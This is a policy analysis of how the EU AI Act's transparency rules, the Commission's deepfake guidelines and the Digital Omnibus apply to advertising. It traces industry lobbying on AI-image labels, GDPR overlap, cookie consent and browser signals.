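Industry sources acknowledge that people want transparency about AI. The American IAB (2026) wrote in its first framework, from January, that broad majorities want transparency when companies use AI. According to Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing*, the World Federation of Advertisers considers synthetic humans the clearest case for a label because research consistently finds public unease about them. IAB Europe's white paper cites a BVDW survey of 2,507 people in Germany, almost three quarters of whom said they would avoid an AI product if it was not transparent how it worked. The question was about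 products, not adverts, and people who ask for transparency may not read the labels. Still, these groups have little reason to exaggerate the demand for transparency.

There is also some evidence that people need labels to recognise AI-generated images. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found in 2022 that participants could tell synthetic faces from real ones only about 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Participants also rated the synthetic faces as slightly more trustworthy. The study tested portraits, not adverts, but an advert in which an invented customer praises a face cream also depends on viewers trusting the customer.

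### What other groups asked for

The European Advertising Standards Alliance (EASA), which coordinates the national bodies that enforce the industry's own advertising codes, made the most detailed case for advertising. In November 2025, EASA (2025) told the working group drafting the code that a realistic image should need a label only if viewers could identify a specific person, object, place or event in it. The invented customer would then need no label, because she is not an identifiable person. EASA also wanted the lighter duty to apply to adverts that did count as deepfakes, arguing that advertising is "evidently creative". It repeated the argument about the implied truth effect without giving a source.

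The final code, which appeared on 10 June 2026, is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act. One section covers marking by providers, the other covers labelling by deployers, and an annex offers an optional EU icon. The code left the meaning of "deepfake" to the Commission's guidelines, so the lobbying that summer concentrated on the draft guidelines.

EuroCommerce, the retail association whose members include Amazon, H&M, Inditex and Ikea, wrote to the Commission on 18 June. Its letter, *Concerns disproportionate broad scope AI Act Guidelines on transparency* (2026), asked the Commission not to treat commercial content as a deepfake unless it was meant to mislead, impersonated people or undermined their rights. EuroCommerce gave the example of generating a living room to show off a sofa. A Reuters report in Claims Journal, *AI-Generated Ads Should Be Exempt From EU Transparency Rules,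 Retail Association Says* (2026), described the letter as a broader request to exempt AI-generated adverts.

Labelling rules could affect many of the pictures retailers used. Reuters reported that the online fashion retailer Zalando had used AI to cut the cost of producing content by 90 per cent, and that H&M and Zara were using AI-generated clones of models.

Eight associations of broadcasters and radio stations, including egta, which represents the companies that sell their advertising time, made a similar complaint in their *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026). They objected that the draft judged content by its effect on the most easily misled viewer. Four technology associations, BSA, CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and ITI, followed in July with a *Joint Industry Statement* (2026). They wanted the Commission to exempt content that the person depicted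 had authorised, and to drop a test that denied the lighter duty to content with a "primarily informative or commercial purpose".

The final guidelines of 20 July answered these demands as follows.

| Demand | Who asked | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Count only things that really exist or that viewers can identify | EASA, *Joint Industry Statement* | No. Anything that could plausibly exist counts |
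| Count only content that is meant to mislead | EuroCommerce | No. The content must be capable of misleading people, but intent is irrelevant |
| Judge content by its effect on an average viewer | Broadcasters' joint letter | No. Children, older people and others who are easier to mislead count if they are likely to see it |
| Exempt content that the person depicted has authorised | *Joint Industry Statement* | No such exception in the example of a celebrity influencer in an advert |
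| Leave out retouching and generated backgrounds | EuroCommerce | Mostly yes, unless the result misleads people about the product |
| Treat adverts as evidently creative | EASA | Sometimes, depending on the advert |
| Drop the "primarily commercial" test | *Joint Industry Statement* | Partly. The test is now whether the content is "exclusively" informative or commercial |

The industry lost the argument over the definition but did better on the examples, which are what most advertisers will look at. In these, an ad showing a real car against an AI-generated landscape needs no label, nor does one showing AI-generated mice arguing about cheese. EuroCommerce's example of a sofa in an AI-generated living room would not need one either, if the sofa looked as it does in the shop. "Enhancing" the sofa is riskier, because an image that makes a product look better than it is can be a deepfake.

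Changing "primarily" to "exclusively" could matter a great deal, since few adverts have no creative element at all. Gleiss Lutz still describes the exclusion as covering content that "primarily" serves a commercial purpose, but the final text excludes less. The Commission's examples limit the change, however. The lighter duty does not cover a teleshopping-style video in which simulated customers demonstrate a product, or a synthetic influencer who only shows how a sponsored product works. The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice could interpret the exclusion differently.

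In *Gen AI disclosure* (2026), EASA welcomed the advertising examples but regretted that the Commission had stretched the definition beyond the Act's wording. EASA is now writing its own guidance for advertisers.

The American IAB's voluntary framework, revised in August 2026, leads to similar results for pictures. Under it, a retailer should label furniture images generated from prompts without photographing the furniture or the room, but a company need not label a real photograph of its product set against a generated kitchen. However, the framework exempts generic synthetic voiceovers, whereas Gleiss Lutz reads the EU guidelines as covering even an anonymous voice if it sounds real. A company that follows only the American framework could therefore break EU law.

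### Who labels the picture of a shoe

Suppose a shoe brand hires an agency, which uses an image generator to make a picture of a running shoe with a thicker sole than the real one. A newspaper's website then shows the advert to a reader in Lyon.

The AI-generated picture of the shoe probably needs a label because it misleads the viewer about the product. If the agency had photographed the shoe and generated only the park behind it, the picture normally wouldn't need a label.

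IAB Austria, the national association, published a guide with the law firm act legal Austria in September 2026 on who is responsible in such cases. Rijo (2026), in *Agencies, not clients, usually carry AI label duty, IAB Austria guide says*, summarises its answer:

- The agency normally has to label the picture, because it operates the AI tool and is therefore the deployer.
- The brand has no duty if it only ordered the advert, but it can become a deployer too if it chooses the tool or writes the prompts.
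- The newspaper has no duty if it only shows the picture, but it can acquire one if it uses AI to personalise the advert for its readers.

The Commission's guidelines support the main points. A company that commissions an advert without controlling how the agency uses AI is not a deployer, and neither is a publisher that merely passes on someone else's content. The company that provides the image generator must itself mark the output in machine-readable form.

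Advertising software often shows one picture in many sizes. The German advertising federation's guide, ZAW (2026), requires the label to be visible in every format when a person first sees the advert, though the letters "AI" are enough. IAB Austria advises companies to agree in their contracts who is responsible for labels and who bears the cost if one is missing.

The two national guides seem to differ on older adverts. According to ZAW, companies need not go back and label adverts they generated before 2 August 2026. IAB Austria agrees, but says an older advert needs a label once a company publishes or serves it again. As Rijo points out, software serves an advert afresh each time a page loads, so a picture from June that is still running in September might need a label.

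An advert that deceives buyers by showing a shoe with a thicker sole than the real one would be unlawful even with a label. Gleiss Lutz notes that a correctly labelled advert can still be unfair under consumer law. A legal article, *Labelling deepfakes under EU law*, argues that EU rules on misleading advertising and unfair commercial practices can also require a label. On that view, advertisers would have had to label their most deceptive images even if they had been completely exempt from Article 50.

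### How many companies have rules

IAB Europe's surveys give some idea of how far advertising companies regulate their own use of AI. The first, IAB Europe (2025), found that 85 per cent of companies surveyed used AI tools for marketing, most often for targeting (64 per cent) and generating content (61 per cent). About 60 per cent had assessed the AI Act's effect on their business or were doing so, according to PPC Land's *IAB Europe reveals AI widespread across digital advertising with 85% adoption rate*. Those that had finished their assessment rated their readiness at an average of 6 out of 10.

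The second survey came out in September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *IAB Europe finds 86% use AI for marketing* that 86 per cent of respondents used AI for marketing and 78 per cent had formally put someone in charge of AI governance, but only 48 per cent had rules specifically for AI in advertising. Nineteen of the 50 respondents were still assessing the AI Act, and 31 wanted guidance from the industry.

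Of the 50 respondents, 48 per cent is 24 companies. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and this one was probably not random, since IAB Europe (2026) openly invited companies to take part. The first survey had only 95 respondents, so the rise from 85 to 86 per cent is not evidence of a trend.

The 48 per cent figure for rules is still awkward for an industry that offers self-regulation as an alternative to broad legal duties. Companies that volunteer for a survey about AI have probably thought about it more than most, so the share with rules across the whole industry may well be lower.

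## Data protection overlap and the Digital Omnibus, 2025 to 2026

The AI Act applies alongside the GDPR, so a company that profiles people with AI has to comply with both. The advertising industry complains that this makes companies do the same work twice. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to simplify EU digital law. One part, the AI omnibus, amends the AI Act and became law in July 2026. The other part, the data omnibus, would amend the GDPR and the cookie rules and is still under negotiation. IAB Europe's public lobbying has concentrated on the data omnibus.

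### Which duties overlap

If an employer uses software that profiles people to choose who sees a job advert, it needs a legal basis for the profiling under the GDPR, such as consent. It probably also has to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned. Under the AI Act, software that targets job adverts is high-risk, so its provider has to manage risks, document the system and build in automatic logging. The employer, as deployer, has to oversee the system and keep its logs.

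*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025) compares the two laws for the European Parliament's industry committee.

| Subject | GDPR | AI Act | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Compulsory if the use of data is likely to put people at high risk | Fundamental rights impact assessment by some deployers of high-risk systems | Partly duplicate |
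| Records | How a company uses personal data | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Partly duplicate |
| Security | Measures appropriate to the risk | Robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Similar aim, different standards |
| Information for people | Which data a company uses, and why | That a high-risk system is in use, and its role in important decisions | Side by side |
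| Legal basis | Necessary for any use of personal data | None provided | GDPR only |
| Responsibility | Controller | Provider and deployer | Side by side |

The study's summary calls the transparency duties redundant too, but the analysis behind it describes two different sets of information.

The laws also define high risk differently. Under the GDPR, it depends on how likely and severe the harm is in each case, whereas the AI Act lists high-risk systems. An auction system that tracks people across hundreds of sites could therefore need a GDPR assessment without being high-risk under the AI Act. Graux and colleagues consider this burdensome but not contradictory, because the laws have different purposes. They warn that harmonising the duties could blur the protection each law offers.

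The duplicate impact assessment would rarely affect an ordinary advertiser. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights assessment only from public bodies, companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems, so a carmaker recruiting engineers would not need one. Deployers covered by Article 27 can build on an existing data protection assessment. The duty also applies only to high-risk systems, and IAB Europe says that most uses of AI in advertising are not high-risk. If so, most of the sector has little AI Act paperwork that could overlap with its GDPR paperwork.

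A more realistic problem arises when the provider updates the recruitment software. The employer may not understand what has changed. The provider may have to repeat its own checks under the AI Act, but Graux and colleagues found it unclear whether the employer must also redo its assessments.

The AI Act and the GDPR came closest to conflict over sensitive data. To find out whether software hides job adverts from an ethnic group, a company may need data on people's ethnicity. The original AI Act allowed companies to use such data to correct bias in high-risk systems but supplied no legal basis under the GDPR, so they had to find one elsewhere. The AI omnibus has since extended the legal basis for some bias correction work, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

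### Risk assessments and legitimate interest

In its July 2025 white paper on AI, IAB Europe (2025) asked the EU to align risk assessments under the AI Act with those under the GDPR. It welcomed plans by the Commission and the European Data Protection Board for joint guidance on the two laws. Web searches found no published version of the guidance by early December 2026. In *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of slides for a 2026 conference session, Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia noted that the omnibus negotiations could still change both laws, which would make such guidance hard to finish.

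IAB Europe had been more specific in 2024, when the board consulted on guidelines about legitimate interest. To rely on legitimate interest, a company must need the data for a legitimate purpose, and people's rights must not outweigh the company's interests. According to the board's draft, intrusive profiling, such as following people across websites and devices, would hardly ever pass that test.

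IAB Europe objected to ruling out whole categories of advertising in advance. It wanted the board to accept legitimate interest for limited targeting, such as offering existing customers similar products, and to recognise it as a key legal basis for training AI models. It also opposed telling people the result of the balancing test, arguing that the information would be too technical to help them.

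This request sits awkwardly with the TCF, which by then no longer let vendors use legitimate interest for personalised advertising.

Proposed EU rules on AI training have moved closer to IAB Europe's position. The data omnibus would confirm that legitimate interest can justify developing and operating AI, subject to the balancing test. Clifford Chance's *EDPB and EDPS opine on bold changes to European digital regulation* (2026) reports that the data protection authorities supported this but asked for more safeguards. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, October 2026) reported that member states were likely to approve what campaigners call a blanket permission for AI training. No source links the proposal to IAB Europe's reply, and AI developers had a far bigger stake in it.

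### The AI omnibus

The AI omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied six days later. For advertising, the omnibus mainly delays obligations. The National Law Review reports that the duties for systems listed in Annex III, which include software for targeted job adverts, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Some other high-risk systems have until 2028. Providers of older image generators also received the short grace period for machine-readable marking.

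From 2 December 2026, the law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Technology associations led the public lobbying. In March 2026, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) urged Parliament and the Council to do more than tidy up the rules. It cited an estimate that complying with regulation in general costs around €500 billion a year across the EU, which shows little about what the AI Act costs. In April, BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) called for a quick agreement.

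FEDMA took part from the advertising side. In February, FEDMA (2026) had argued that simplification should reduce companies' paperwork and also make it easier for them to innovate. Its April announcement, *Industry Welcomes Digital Omnibus on AI and Calls for Swift, Simplified Agreement* (2026), describes a joint statement that is probably the one BSA published. The signatories wanted the duty to register AI systems to depend on risk.

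IAB Europe is not known to have signed either statement. Its February 2026 release on the omnibus covers personal data and consent and does not mention the AI Act. The delay helps some of its members, but there is no evidence that the association obtained it.

### A narrower meaning of "personal data"

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so a narrower definition would remove some advertising data from the law's scope. IAB Europe wants the definition to follow *EDPS v SRB*, a Court of Justice ruling of September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key linking codes to names. The Court held that such data can be personal for the organisation that holds the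 key, but not necessarily for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

IAB Europe (2026) called on legislators to base the test on the practical means available to each organisation. In *European Commission's Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2026), its French member, Alliance Digitale, also welcomed the Commission's plan to write the ruling into the GDPR.

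The effect would vary within the industry. A firm that counts how many people saw an advert, using coded records it cannot link to anyone, might fall outside the GDPR. A buying platform has a weaker case, because it uses an identifier to look up a reader's profile. The Court has already decided a similar question about reasonable means against IAB Europe, in the TCF case.

The member states did not accept the Commission's new definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the GDPR's existing wording and added standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Trade reporting describes the Council's text as a "relative definition". Both descriptions can be right, since the Court already interprets the existing wording as relative. In that case, IAB Europe would keep the benefit of the ruling without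 the new definition.

### Cookies and the browser signal

Two proposed articles have caused most of the argument. Article 88a would move the consent rules for cookies that involve personal data from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR. It would require a "reject all" button, exempt some low-risk uses from consent, and stop a site from asking again for six months after a refusal. Article 88b would require sites and apps to obey a machine-readable signal from the user's browser or operating system, so that people could set their choices there instead of in each banner.

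If the reader in Lyon set her browser to refuse tracking, an online shop would have to obey the signal without showing her a banner. Her newspaper could still ask for her consent, because the Commission exempted news media from that requirement.

To reduce "consent fatigue", the tendency of people to click through banners without thinking, IAB Europe wants the law to require consent only for uses with a higher impact. Its 2024 reply on legitimate interest gave examples of uses it considered low-impact. Regulators in France, Italy and Spain had already exempted some audience measurement, and Finland's regulator had accepted a cookie that showed *Helsingin Sanomat* readers a particular front-page advert once a day. These exceptions are modest and do not involve profiling anyone.

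The objections to Article 88b are more contentious. On 18 February 2026, IAB Europe and 15 other associations, including FEDMA, the World Federation of Advertisers and several publishers' groups, signed a joint statement, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). They argued that a central signal could not provide the "specific and informed" consent the GDPR requires, would strengthen a few powerful companies, and would stop publishers from explaining how advertising pays for free content.

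The first argument applies only to signals that give consent. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, but users don't have to give a specific reason for refusing. Even consent given by signal could be specific, in principle. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied* (Rijo, 2026) describes Advanced Data Protection Control, a design from Vienna that lets users consent to particular purposes and companies.

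The argument about market power is better, since a handful of companies make the main browsers. But Google makes the most popular one, and campaigners say it led the lobbying against Article 88b. Google may have expected to lose more from refusals than it gained from controlling the signal. Smaller rivals could still be harmed more than Google.

The statement also said that earlier EU initiatives had found central consent tools unworkable. However, Dachwitz (2026) writes in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* that browsers introduced a "Do Not Track" signal more than 15 years ago, but the advertising industry ignored it, and industry resistance later defeated Parliament's attempt to make a similar signal binding. On this account, the earlier signals failed largely because companies were free to ignore them.

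### The publishers' 90 per cent

On 3 December 2026, four publishers' associations warned that the consent rules could cost news titles up to 90 per cent of their advertising revenue. EPC's *European press publishers warn Digital Omnibus consent rules could cut ad revenue* (2026) gives this figure as an upper limit and does not explain alongside it how it was calculated. The publishers say a lack of consent would disrupt the delivery and measurement of adverts as well as their targeting.

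A calculation shows how much the figure depends on that claim. Suppose 80 of 100 readers consent today, and an advert earns 30 per cent as much when the reader refuses as when the reader consents. If every reader refused, revenue would fall by 65 per cent. For revenue to fall by 90 per cent, an advert shown without consent would have to earn only about 8 per cent as much as one shown with it.

These numbers are invented, and real ones differ between newspapers. Still, a 90 per cent loss would happen only if consent collapsed and adverts shown to readers who refused it were almost worthless. The Commission's exemption for news media also makes that outcome less likely, though publishers may doubt that it would protect the advertising companies they rely on. Publishers want to be able to ask for consent on those companies' behalf.

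### From the Council's deletion to Parliament's delay

On 19 March 2026, IAB Europe held a roundtable with a Commission official and a Danish diplomat, moderated by a Microsoft lobbyist. IAB Europe's *Getting the Digital Omnibus Right* (2026) lists the association's conclusions, including that Article 88b would lower consent rates and so threaten services that depend on advertising. On 2 June, the association publicised an open letter in which 46 companies asked for more time to assess both articles. Its *Industry Coalition Calls for the Digital Omnibus to truly Deliver Simplification* (2026) says the companies feared legal uncertainty and economic disruption.

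Sixteen days later, the Council's negotiating text no longer contained Article 88b, but the timing is not evidence that the letter caused the change. Dachwitz attributes the deletion to intensive lobbying and names Germany and France among the governments opposed to the article. Max Schrems of the privacy group noyb blamed Google and several member states. Media groups had also protested, and in May the EBU, the association of public service broadcasters, publicised a letter against both articles (EBU, 2026). In February, CCIA Europe had warned in its *Position Paper on the Proposal for a Digital Omnibus Regulation* (2026) that browser-based consent would add complexity. IAB Europe had also opposed Article 88b, but no source credits it with the deletion.

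In September, 19 consumer groups, digital rights organisations, businesses and academic groups asked the EU to restore Article 88b. noyb's *Open Letter* argues that binding signals would save people hundreds of millions of hours a year and that California already requires companies to respect them. The signatories dislike most of the omnibus but call Article 88b the one simplification that would help the public. One signatory, the Norwegian company Kobler, sells contextual advertising and could gain business if fewer people agreed to tracking.

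The member states agreed their mandate on 21 October, and the Council of the EU announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the mandate removes Articles 88a and 88b. It still lists six purposes for which cookies would need no consent, including measuring audiences, measuring contextual adverts and capping how often an advert appears. If a user refused consent, a site would have to wait four months before asking again.

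The mandate gives IAB Europe much of what it wanted on cookies. It includes no browser signal and would allow several low-impact uses without consent. These exemptions resemble the examples in IAB Europe's 2024 reply, but national regulators already allowed some of them, so governments may have copied existing practice. Personalised advertising would still need consent.

Parliament has yet to adopt a position, and the trilogue cannot begin until it does. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores members on privacy. In late October, Rijo found no date for a vote, and web searches found no vote since then. Ireland is due to negotiate for the member states, but its presidency ends on 31 December. In their December warning, the publishers again asked legislators to delete Article 88b, so they apparently think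 it could still be adopted.

### Is existing law enough?

While IAB Europe sought changes to privacy law, it also tried to prevent new rules in the Digital Fairness Act, the planned consumer law. In July 2025 it and several national associations sent the Commission a joint letter. IAB Europe's *Advertising Industry Calls on the European Commission* (2025) says they wanted clear evidence of gaps in existing law before any new rules, and asked the Commission to limit its impact assessments to areas that the law did not already regulate. That limit would make gaps harder to find, because a law can cover a practice and still fail to stop it.

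IAB Europe's position on enforcement also shifted. The July letter urged the Commission to prioritise enforcing existing rules. In October, the association asked for guidance first, then targeted enforcement against harmful or intentional practices. It also complained that flaws in the Commission's consultation could bias the results towards new legislation.

In February 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Addicted to the algorithm* made a more direct accusation, that IAB Europe "opposes enabling consumers to opt out of personalised advertising". IAB Europe replied in *Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) Europe responded* (2026) that the GDPR already gives people this right, and that the TCF goes further by allowing personalised advertising only if people opt in.

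The accusation is too strong if taken literally, because IAB Europe does not oppose the existing right to refuse tracking. But two days before its reply, it had signed the statement against Article 88b, which would have made tracking much easier to refuse by letting people do so once in their browser. The reply also presents opt-in as the industry's standard, although IAB Europe had asked the data protection board in 2024 to keep some targeted advertising possible without consent.

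The reply also opposed any duty to assess whether consumers are vulnerable, arguing that companies would have to collect more sensitive data to find out. This is a serious objection to checking individuals but a weaker one to checking a whole campaign, because a gambling company can consider whether its adverts exploit addicts without identifying each one.

The European Commission's study of October 2026 provides some of the evidence that the industry had asked for. It found that the online advertising market harms advertisers, publishers and the public. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, had brought only piecemeal improvements in transparency. Under the DSA, it was still unclear how well large platforms prevent their advertising systems from harming people. Better enforcement might fix part of that, as IAB Europe argues, but it cannot fill the gaps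 that the study identified in the rules themselves. These gaps concern transparency, user control, safety and competition, so they undermine the claim that existing law is comprehensive, but they do not justify every new duty that campaigners want in the Digital Fairness Act.
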